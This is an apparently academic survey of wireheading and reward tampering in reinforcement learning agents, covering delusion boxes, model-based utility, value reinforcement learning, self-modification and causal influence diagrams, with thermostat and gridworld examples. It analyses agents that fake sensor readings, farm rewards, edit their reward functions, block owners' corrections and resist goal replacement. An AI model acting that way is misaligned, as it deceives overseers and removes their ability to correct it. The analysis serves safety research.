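With the reset action available, PPO did worse than with no homeostatic reward at all. With normalisation, it learned DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs from the task reward alone, and in all 20 with slow-growing needs and no reset action. Adding the reset action reduced this to one run. Penalising each press helped: 3 of 20 runs learned the task with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 did with penalties of 0.1 and 1. In a simplified version of DoorKey, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011.

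Metoyer wrote down hypotheses before each of the four rounds of experiments, and 9 of the 23 failed. Five of these concerned *farming*, in which an agent repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to satisfy the same need. A formula for how tempting farming would be did not predict when agents farmed. Larger bonuses did not cause farming when the updates were not normalised, and letting agents start near the goal did not prevent it. Metoyer expected 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs to farm when needs grew fastest, but none was still farming at the end of training. In a control that rewarded each event only once, the scoring rule classified all ten runs as farming because it also counted agents that had learned nothing. Another failed hypothesis was that agents learn faster when their needs keep growing.

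The other three predictions were about tampering. Normalisation did not increase the number of agents that pressed the reset action repeatedly, because every agent with access to it already did. At a penalty of 0.1, Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to keep pressing and only 3 to learn the task, but 7 kept pressing and all 20 learned it. Metoyer also expected at least a fifth of the agents that had reached the goal and later failed to have partly learned the task first, but only 7 of 77 had. Most of the others had reached the goal by chance and never learned to reach it again.

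## Goals defined on an inferred state of the world

A reward maximiser uses the delusion box because its goal depends only on the reward it receives. People also care about things they can't currently perceive. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives the example of a dog owner whose dogs are out of sight. Hearing nothing, the owner infers that they are resting in the kitchen and judges from this mental model that they are reasonably happy. Watching a film doesn't change the model, because the owner knows that films are make-believe.

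Hibbard proposes giving artificial agents a utility function that works the same way, in two steps. First, the agent infers a model of its environment from the history. A model $q$ is a program that can make random choices and has internal states, as a POMDP does. The agent picks the model that best combines fit with simplicity:

$$\hat q = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\;2^{-|q|}$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ produces the observations in the history $h$ in response to the actions in $h$, and $|q|$ is the length of $q$ in bits. Second, the utility function scores the model's internal states. The agent can't be sure which states occurred, so it averages over every possible sequence $z$ of them:

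$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, \hat q)\;u_{\hat q}(h, z)$$

For the thermostat, let $u_{\hat q}$ be 1 if the room is hot and 0 if it is cold. The sum is then the probability that the room is hot, given everything the thermostat has done and read. After a step of heating and a "hot" reading, the probability is 0.9 × 0.95 / 0.86, or about 0.99. After heating and a "cold" reading, it is 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.14, or about 0.32. Averaged over the two readings, heating scores 0.9. If the thermostat warms its sensor instead, it is certain to read "hot". But its model includes the effect of the heating element, so the reading gives it no information about the room, and the probability stays at 0.2.

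| Action | Expected reward for a "hot" reading | Expected utility of a hot room |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| Warm the sensor | 1 | 0.2 |

The calculation works only because the history includes actions. A utility function that depended only on the readings would give a "hot" reading the same score whether or not the thermostat had warmed its own sensor.

In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, the agent also needs its observations to act well. A hidden switch is on or off, and a fair coin resets it every four steps. The agent sees the switch unless it turns on a delusion box, which shows it whatever it chooses. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the next position of the switch. An agent that watches the switch is always right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on,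 it can only guess, and averages 0.5. The agent can discover that the switch is separate from what it sees by turning the box on for a step or two and then off again. The old position reappears, so something other than the observation must have stored it.

The agent avoids the box here because the information is useful. It needs to look only once after each toss, so it could use the box on the other steps without losing anything. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. The thermostat doesn't need its readings either, because the room's next temperature depends only on the heater. It could heat the room and warm its sensor at the same time and still score 0.9. A model-based utility function therefore removes the reward for self-deception, but it gives the agent a reason to protect its sensors only when their readings might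 change what it does.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

Somebody still has to write the utility function. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose that the agent learn it from rewards. They consider a single action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. A *principal*, the person or program whose goal the agent should serve, observes the state and sends an *inner reward*

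$$\check r = u^*(s)$$

where $u^*$ is the principal's true utility function. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors, which a *self-delusion function* $d_s$ represents. This function works like the program in the delusion box, so the agent receives only $r = d_s(\check r)$, which equals $\check r$ if the sensors are intact.

A value reinforcement learner treats $r$ as evidence about $u^*$. It begins with a probability $C(u)$ for each candidate utility function and rules out the candidates that would have given a different reward in $s$:

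$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(u)\,[u(s) = r]}{C(r \mid s)}, \qquad C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u'} C(u')\,[u'(s) = r]$$

The bracket is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Write $B(s \mid a)$ for the probability that the agent assigns to reaching $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ for the probability that it assigns to receiving $r$ there. The value of an action averages utility over the possible states, rewards and utility functions:

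$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r)$$

By itself, this changes nothing, because every candidate consistent with a reward of $r$ gives the state a score of $r$, so $V(a)$ is the expected reward. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth −1 to its principal, and probability 1/3 to the hypothesis that it is worth 1. An undecided board is worth 0 under both. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its reward at 1, the evidence rules out the first hypothesis, and the program expects a utility of 1. Tampering with the evidence has made losing, an easier goal, appear to be the correct one.

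The remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. An action is *consistency preserving* if, in every state $s$ that it might lead to and for every reward $r$,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The left side is the probability of receiving $r$, and the right side is the probability that $r$ is what the principal would honestly send. In the chess example, a reward fixed at 1 after a loss is certain to arrive but has only a 1/3 probability of being honest, so the agent may not take that action. For any permitted action, the two probabilities cancel:

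$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\,C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(u)\,[u(s) = r] = C(u)$$

Substituting this into the value gives Everitt and Hutter's theorem:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The formula no longer includes the reward, so the agent gains nothing by distorting it. Losing without tampering is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program ranks the undecided board higher. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

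They also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four conditions of the reward channel. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a faked maximum reward. Under most settings, the constraint limited the other agent to states where the reward channel was undistorted.

The theorem covers one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions to future work. It also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree in every state with intact sensors, and that at least one action is permitted. Concluding that the agent learns the true $u^*$ requires a further assumption that the sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately distorts them.

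The designer has to supply two sets of beliefs, $B$ and $C$, that agree with each other, which is hard, but doesn't have to list the ways of tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from a few states in which the sensors are known to be intact. For each possible reward, each such state gives one linear equation in the unknown probabilities $C(u)$. In the toy world, with seven rewards and ten candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. A realistic set of candidates would be vastly larger, and perhaps no choice of $C$ would fit.

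The assumption that a permitted action exists can also fail when the reward signal is slightly noisy. Suppose a thermostat assigns probability 0.8 to its owner wanting a hot room and 0.2 to the owner wanting a cold one. The owner sends 1 if satisfied and 0 if not, and the message arrives correctly 95% of the time. In a hot room, the honest reward is 1 with probability 0.8, but the predicted probability of receiving 1 is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. In a cold room, the figures are 0.2 and 0.23. The two probabilities differ in both cases, so the thermostat has no permitted action. Everitt and Hutter list as an open question what happens when the probabilities agree only approximately.

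The constraint doesn't exclude all tampering either. On an undecided board the honest reward is certain to be 0, so the program may fix its reward at 0. (Everitt and Hutter say that it may also do this after a loss, but the honest reward is then 1 or −1, so a fixed 0 fails their test.) The program has no incentive to fix its reward at 0, and Everitt and Hutter expect the effort required to deter it in practice.

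### Finding the goal's concepts in the model

Both proposals score states of the world, and the designer has to describe those states before the agent has learned a model that contains them. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, calls this problem *ontology identification*. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. An agent like AIXI represents the world as a program together with a history of observations and actions, so somebody must find out which parts of the program's computation represent carbon atoms before the diamond can be counted. The program may also describe the world in terms of quantum mechanics, where atoms are not basic objects and it is often unclear whether something in the program corresponds to an atom.

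Hibbard proposes writing the goal as a specification that the agent matches against its model once it has one. Until then, a temporary utility function rewards the agent for learning. A person's health, for example, could be specified by a name, photographs, recordings and a description of what being healthy means. Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing in the model, or several things, and that the approach is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but replies that designers know a good deal about the physical world and that current methods can already recognise people and objects from such descriptions. This reply is fair for goals that resemble things we can photograph, but less convincing for an agent whose model goes beyond our science.

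De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tries to translate the goal when the model changes. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five cells. De Blanc's method looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, and another map back, so that each model predicts the other's transitions and observations as accurately as possible. A new state $s'$ then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to:

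$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_{s}\phi(s \mid s')\,U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

In the best of ten runs, each end cell mapped to the corresponding old end cell, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle cell mapped to the old second or third with about equal probability. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1, and every other cell had a utility of 0, as one would hope.

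This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, the same map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, but nothing in the old goal justifies treating the middle cell as half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

The designer can also fix the concepts before the agent learns. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) describes models whose internal state is a list of named concepts, each either true or false. The designer supplies rules in a formal logic, for example that the agent is never in the same cell as a wall, and the model learns from images with only a few labels per run. The goal is a formula over the same concepts, so no translation is needed. But the designer must think of the relevant concepts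 in advance, whereas Soares was worried about agents that discover new ones.

### Models that fit equally well

Two models can fit the same history but imply different amounts of utility. Some of these differences result from coincidence. In Hibbard's other example, a hidden variable changes unexpectedly 1% of the time. If the changes coincided with one of the agent's actions, the agent might infer that the action caused them. Longer training makes such coincidences unlikely.

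Picking a single best model is still risky. Suppose a thermostat gives probability 0.6 to a model in which its main heater works and makes the room hot 90% of the time, and probability 0.4 to one in which a valve is stuck and the heater succeeds only 20% of the time. A backup heater succeeds 70% of the time in either case, and the thermostat can test the valve first without any loss. If it plans only with the more probable model, it has no reason to test, because it expects a 0.9 chance of success from the main heater either way. Averaged over both models, the main heater's chance without a test is only 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A thermostat that weights both models by their probabilities will test the valve and use the backup if it is stuck, which raises the chance to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. Averaging over models, as AIXI does, is therefore better, provided that the goal's concepts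 can be found in each model.

Two models can make identical predictions but differ internally, so further evidence can't settle every disagreement. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. In their setup, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, meaning that the parts are independent once that variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if she could work hers out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone.

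In one direction, Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his variable, since knowing it leaves no dependence between the two parts. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of $X_1$, and likewise of $X_2$. In the other direction, Bob's variable must capture everything the two parts have in common, which includes Alice's variable if she can determine it from either part alone. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

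Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of it, and once it is known, the details of one region give almost no information about those of another. This makes "hot room" a good candidate for a goal that still applies after the model changes. But the concept should be defined over regions that the agent can't heat one at a time. If the agent can warm the air around its sensor separately, that region becomes a bad guide to the rest. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't supply it, and many things people care about may not meet its conditions.

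Everitt and Hutter raise a related difficulty for goals themselves. A sensor is part of the world, so "the sensor reads hot" is a goal about the state of the world, and an agent with that goal will warm its sensor. Such a goal is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, so no reward can rule it out. Designers could restrict the candidates to utility functions that ignore the condition of the sensors, or give the others a low prior probability, but they would need to know which parts of the model represent the sensors.

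Examples from people can help identify the goal if they are varied enough. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a case where a linear map translates an AI model's features into a human evaluator's concepts. In this case, the goal is unambiguous if the behaviour that the evaluator understands correctly varies enough in those features. If every example showed either a hot room with a warm sensor or a cold room with a cold sensor, it would be impossible to tell from the examples whether the evaluator cared about the room or the sensor.

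### Choosing the evidence

An agent that infers its goal or its model from observations may be able to influence what it infers by choosing what to observe. The chess program that lost on purpose did this. Everitt and Hutter point out that agents could do the same when they learn a goal by watching people or asking them for advice. They expect a similar constraint to work for these agents.

For beliefs about the world, probability theory provides some protection. Before the thermostat reads its sensor, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a heated room being hot. Afterwards this rises to 0.99 or falls to 0.32, but the average, weighted by the probability of each reading, is still 0.9. An agent that updates correctly can't expect to raise its estimate merely by looking somewhere else. It gains from looking only if it then acts better. Everitt and Hutter's constraint gives beliefs about the goal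 the same property.

The protection depends on the agent knowing how its actions affect its observations. A thermostat whose model omits that its heating element is next to the sensor would treat a "hot" reading in an unheated room as evidence about the room, and raise the probability of a hot room from 0.2 to about 0.83. After enough such readings, and with no other source of information, it would wrongly conclude that the element heats the room. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, agrees that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that a bad model causes much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while drying their hair. That is true, but such mistakes usually become obvious, while a thermostat that mistakes heating its sensor for heating the room keeps receiving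 readings that confirm the mistake.

### Systems without an explicit model

All this assumes that the agent has a model for the utility function to refer to. Many trained systems are only networks that turn inputs into actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a capable enough agent must nevertheless have learned how its environment works. Their agent receives a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, and achieves it with at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible probability. If it can do this for goals with up to $n$ steps in sequence, one can recover every transition probability $P$ of the environment from its choices alone, with an error of at most

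$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method gives the agent a series of choices between two goals. For example, the agent can aim for "at most $k$ of the next 100 heating steps leave the room hot" or for "more than $k$ do", and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switches to "at most $k$" when $k$ is around 90, which shows that heating works about 90% of the time. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the theorem implies that the error in this estimate is at most 0.045. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of these probabilities.

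The theorem helps less with locating a goal's concepts than the paper's title suggests. The experimenter states the bets in terms of the environment's states, so to use the method they must already have the concept "hot room" and be able to give it to the agent as a goal. The method then recovers how often heating leads to a hot room, but not where or how the agent represents a hot room. Richens and colleagues say that the policy encodes the model, but that they haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan. The recovered probabilities are those of the real environment, not necessarily the agent's own beliefs. The proof also requires the agent to observe the whole state, so it doesn't cover cases where some quantities are hidden, such as the temperature of the walls.

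*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this last restriction and allows agents that act at random, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals concern the real states, and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, the agent needs its knowledge only for the first choice and can then move at random. Cifuentes adds that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A thermostat trained only to obtain "hot" readings might therefore contain no concept of a hot room.

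Other researchers look inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent trained without an explicit model to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity, to find concepts relevant to planning. Changing the plans built from these concepts changed the agent's behaviour, so this agent does use them, which the theorem could not show. But the researchers had to know which concepts to look for, and Sokoban has few relevant concepts.

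Even if a system contains the right information, getting it to report that information is a separate problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the two outcomes researchers usually contrast. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person with limited evidence would conclude. On the thermostat's data, the two give different answers only when the person has been fooled, for instance by a warm sensor. The paper cites earlier experiments in which a language model's internal activity indicated whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading, so the information can sometimes be found.

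*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this problem and shows that, under certain circumstances, correct feedback during training can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly. But the questions concern variables hidden from the person asking, so the feedback may be wrong. For example, a trainer who sees only a thermometer above a warm heating element would mark "the room is hot" as correct even if the room were cold.

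## Goals that the agent's own actions can change

Every goal depends on something in the world, such as a line of code, a program that computes rewards or the people who make corrections, and the agent's actions may affect any of these. For example, a trainer who relies on a thermometer above a heater gives wrong feedback by accident, but an agent that controls the heater could cause the same feedback deliberately. If that feedback trains the agent, the agent would be changing its own goal. An environment can also rewrite an agent, but here the agent chooses the change, so one can ask whether it has a reason to make it.

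### Three ways to value a future self

Everitt and colleagues model self-modification by giving each action two parts. The first acts on the world, and the second selects the utility function or policy that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that keeps its current one leaves itself unchanged. Choosing a utility function gives as much freedom as choosing a policy, because any policy is optimal for a utility function that equals 1 whenever the latest action follows that policy and 0 otherwise.

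Let $h'$ be the history after the action and the percept that follows it. The agent can then value an action in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma\,V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h') + \gamma\,V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\big]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t}(h') + \gamma\,V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]
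\end{aligned}$$

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent scores the whole future with its present utility function $u_t$ and assumes its present policy $\pi$ will choose all its later actions. A *realistic* agent also uses $u_t$, but recognises that the policy it selects now, $\pi_{t+1}$, will choose the next action.

A thermostat that can operate its own settings menu can change its own goal. Its current goal is a warm house, and if it keeps that goal, the winter will score 10 by it. The menu also offers a goal that any temperature satisfies. If the thermostat switches to that goal, it will stop heating, and the winter will score 100 by the new goal and 0 by the old one.

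| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice | Result by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Switches | 0 |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either | 10 or 0 |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps it | 10 |

The ignorant agent values switching at 10 because it expects to keep heating afterwards. It is indifferent between switching and not switching.

Everitt and colleagues prove that these choices are typical. A hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, by adopting a utility function that gives every history a score of 1. For an ignorant agent, two actions that differ only in the modification have the same value, so an optimal policy may damage itself at any time. For a realistic agent, the theorem is

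$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_t(h_{<t})\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_1(h_{<t})\big)$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the original policy, which must be optimal, and $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy at step $t$, after any self-modification. $Q_1^{\text{re}}$ is the realistic value of an action, measured by the original utility function. Every action the modified agent takes is therefore as good, by that function, as the one the original agent would have taken. The proof goes step by step. If a possible successor would act worse after some percept, the realistic value of selecting it includes that loss, so an optimal agent selects a different one. The theorem covers only histories that actually arise, so a successor could still act badly in situations it never meets.

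Hibbard showed that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict increase in value to do so. Everitt and colleagues later dropped this requirement. Their agent can break ties in any way, so it may replace its code with a faster version that behaves the same way.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" gives the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it set its own utility function to a constant 1. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, and then only has to stop anyone from changing the function back. A realistic agent leaves the function alone, because its future self would otherwise stop trying to win. But it might still make the chess program report wins that never happened, since the paper's theorem does not cover altered inputs.

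Orseau and Ring's *Simpleton Gambit*, an earlier test case from 2011, offers an agent high reward for turning itself into a simpleton that always takes the same action. A realistic agent whose goal is reward should accept, because accepting serves its present goal. The theorem doesn't apply here, because Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts depend on what the agent does in the world and not on how it has modified itself. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions are modifications.

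Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the agent will keep its original goal, whether or not that goal was right. A realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to replace that function. If the designers planned for the utility function to improve as the agent learns, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

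### Causal influence diagrams

A diagram of a decision problem can show what an agent has a reason to influence. A *causal influence diagram* represents the agent's decisions as squares, the quantities whose sum it maximises as diamonds, and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means one thing may directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. In the diagram for an ordinary thermostat, a solid arrow leads from the square "heater" to the circle "room temperature", and another from there to the diamond "reward". A dotted arrow leads from the previous temperature to the heater.

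*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, uses these diagrams to look for *instrumental goals*, meaning events that the agent can cause and that would raise its reward. Two rules do most of the work:

- An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence $X$ only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions to $X$ and on to a reward.
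- If every path from $X$ to a reward goes through the agent's own later decisions, the only reason to influence $X$ is to make it more informative. For example, wiping dust off a thermometer does not warm the room, but it helps the thermostat decide when to heat.

The diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, the arrow from heater to room stays in the diagram even if the heater is broken.

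A diagram of reward tampering needs a node for the program that computes the reward. Two rows run from left to right through time. The lower row contains the states of the world, $S_1 \to S_2 \to S_3$, and the upper row contains the reward function in use at each step, $\Theta_1 \to \Theta_2 \to \Theta_3$. Between the rows, each reward $R_t$ receives one arrow from $S_t$ and one from $\Theta_t$. Each action $A_t$ sends one arrow to the next state and one to the next reward function. Another node, $\Theta_*$, represents the reward function the designers intended, and its arrows to the upper row represent their corrections.

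Two paths now lead from the first action to the reward that follows it:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

A thermostat agent can earn reward by heating the room, or it can edit its reward function so that the same room temperature earns more. Because the edit is a way to get more reward, tampering with the reward function may be an instrumental goal for the agent.

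The paper's main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The designers want the agent to collect diamonds and not rocks. The program has one reward number for each, but it starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two other tiles, each of which flips one of the numbers between −1 and 1. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both numbers to 1 and then collects everything.

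### Judging plans by the current reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for *Gödel machines*, which are programs that rewrite themselves whenever they can prove that the change is worthwhile. At step $k$, the agent scores all the states it predicts with the reward function that it has at that moment:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

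In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent evaluates plans with $\Theta_k$, whose value is already set when the agent chooses $A_k$, so $A_k$ cannot influence it. This removes the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, and switching to a program that gives higher rewards would no longer make a plan look better.

One path through the later reward function remains:

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

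The reward function at step 2 determines what the agent will do then, so it affects a state that the current reward function scores. The designer has to decide whether the agent should take this effect into account. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes this as a choice between predicting what happens if the agent starts with a policy that the world may later alter and predicting what would happen if the agent followed that policy for ever.

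For example, a reward program pays a thermostat 1 for each day at 22 degrees, although the owner meant 18. The owner will correct the program after the first day. The thermostat could block the correction, but this would take the whole first day and leave no time for heating. Over ten days, the two kinds of agent value the options as follows:

| Agent | Allow the correction | Block the correction |
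|---|---|---|
| Plans for later changes | 1 | 9 |
| Ignores later changes | 10 | 9 |

The agent that plans for changes expects to spend nine days at 18 degrees if it allows the correction, and its current function scores those days at 0. It therefore blocks the correction, as the realistic agent would. The agent that ignores changes expects to keep the house at 22 degrees whatever the owner does, so it doesn't spend a day blocking the correction.

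In the grid, the agent that plans for changes avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that ignores changes doesn't avoid the user or touch the two numbers, and it collects diamonds as intended. However, it doesn't seek correction. A thermostat of this kind would unplug the router to free a socket for a second heater, even if the owner's corrections arrived through the router. The same indifference lets the ignorant agent damage itself, so *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* recommends choosing between the two agents based on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to leave it open to correction.

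The paper suggests that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns as if the agent will always choose the best actions later, may ignore changes to the agent's goals. Some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may plan for them.

The analysis depends on certain arrows being absent from the diagram. One assumption is that the reward function does not directly affect the world. This can fail if other people can read the function, because an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Another assumption is that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, an agent that plans for changes to the function might edit it just to see how its user reacts. Finally, the current reward function must score only the state of the world, not which reward function will be running later.

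A goal can also change when nobody edits the reward function. If the function scores the agent's beliefs, as in Hibbard's model-based proposal, its effect depends on how the agent represents them. For example, the list (0.9, 0.1) might mean that the room is probably hot, and the function might reward a high first number. If retraining swaps the meanings of the two numbers, the same function will reward a cold room. An agent that plans for such changes may have a reason to prevent updates to its model of the world, unless the reward function changes to match.

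### Tampering with feedback

Designers often train a reward function on people's feedback, which gives the agent another way to influence its goal. It could hide the complaint button or send itself a fake update from the manufacturer. An agent that plans with its current reward function and ignores later changes has no incentive to do this, but it can't prepare for corrections it could have predicted. If it plans for changes, the incentive returns. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an agent that is sure of its goal has a reason to weaken people's power to override it, even if the goal is benign, whereas an agent that is uncertain about its goal can have a reason to defer to them.

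*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* discusses two ways to use this uncertainty. Both are meant to prevent the agent from influencing the learning process, so that its choice of plan does not change which goal it should expect to end up with. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learner has the same property.

In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ itself and treats feedback as evidence about it. Every path from the feedback to a reward now goes through the agent's later decisions, so by the second rule, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as it can.

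The agent never observes $\Theta_*$, so it cannot learn from experience how feedback relates to $\Theta_*$. The designer therefore has to specify how likely each piece of feedback is under each possible goal. If the designer assumes that owners always report their true wishes, the thermostat will accept reports that it has distorted. If the designer underestimates how reliable owners are, the thermostat may ignore a genuine correction. An agent that seeks better information might also do harm by interrogating people against their will.

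The second approach is *counterfactual*. The designer chooses a fixed, safe policy, and the agent predicts which reward function would have resulted if it had followed that policy. It then acts in the real world to maximise that function. If the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have made the program reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. The agent only has to predict what feedback the safe policy would have led to, and doesn't need a theory of what feedback means. But it may ignore corrections that would not have occurred under the safe policy. If that policy leaves the heating off, the owner would not have complained about the heat, so a complaint about a stuffy bedroom has no effect.

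The paper suggests that the agent learn its goal in one of these two ways but ignore possible changes to the learning process itself. It can then prepare for corrections and has no reason to stop its designers from replacing a faulty learning process. This still requires a good learning process to begin with. The diagrams show only that certain incentives are absent under the stated assumptions, and the paper leaves building and testing practical algorithms to later work.

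### People whose preferences the agent influences

When a machine changes its goal, its designers can judge the result by the goal they gave it. A person's preferences have no such original version, and they change all the time, sometimes because of the system that serves them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process:

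$$\langle S,\ \Theta,\ A,\ T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the usual states and actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a cognitive state of the person, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they evaluate events. The transition rule $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ lets an action change both the person and the world. $R_\theta$ gives the scores the person would assign in state $\theta$, including scores for events that happen while they are in some other state.

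In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His scores for each step are:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The obvious approach is to score each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Over three steps, showing him the theories every time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing gives 30, so the system converts him, although he would originally have hated the idea. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so it would leave him alone.

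A shorter planning horizon doesn't always help. In another example, clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans only one step ahead always serves clickbait, and a longer horizon corrects this. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. They also prove that, in simple cases where influence is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will influence a person if that person's long-run average score is higher after being influenced than under the best policy without influence.

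Two further examples concern Derek and Diana. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would dislike it. He won't pursue it unless the system encourages him. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her. If it does, she becomes energetic and is glad that it did. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for whose preferences should count, and each does badly on at least one example:

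| Standard | Preferences that score the outcome | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts Bob, even in one step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Pushes Derek into a life he dislikes |
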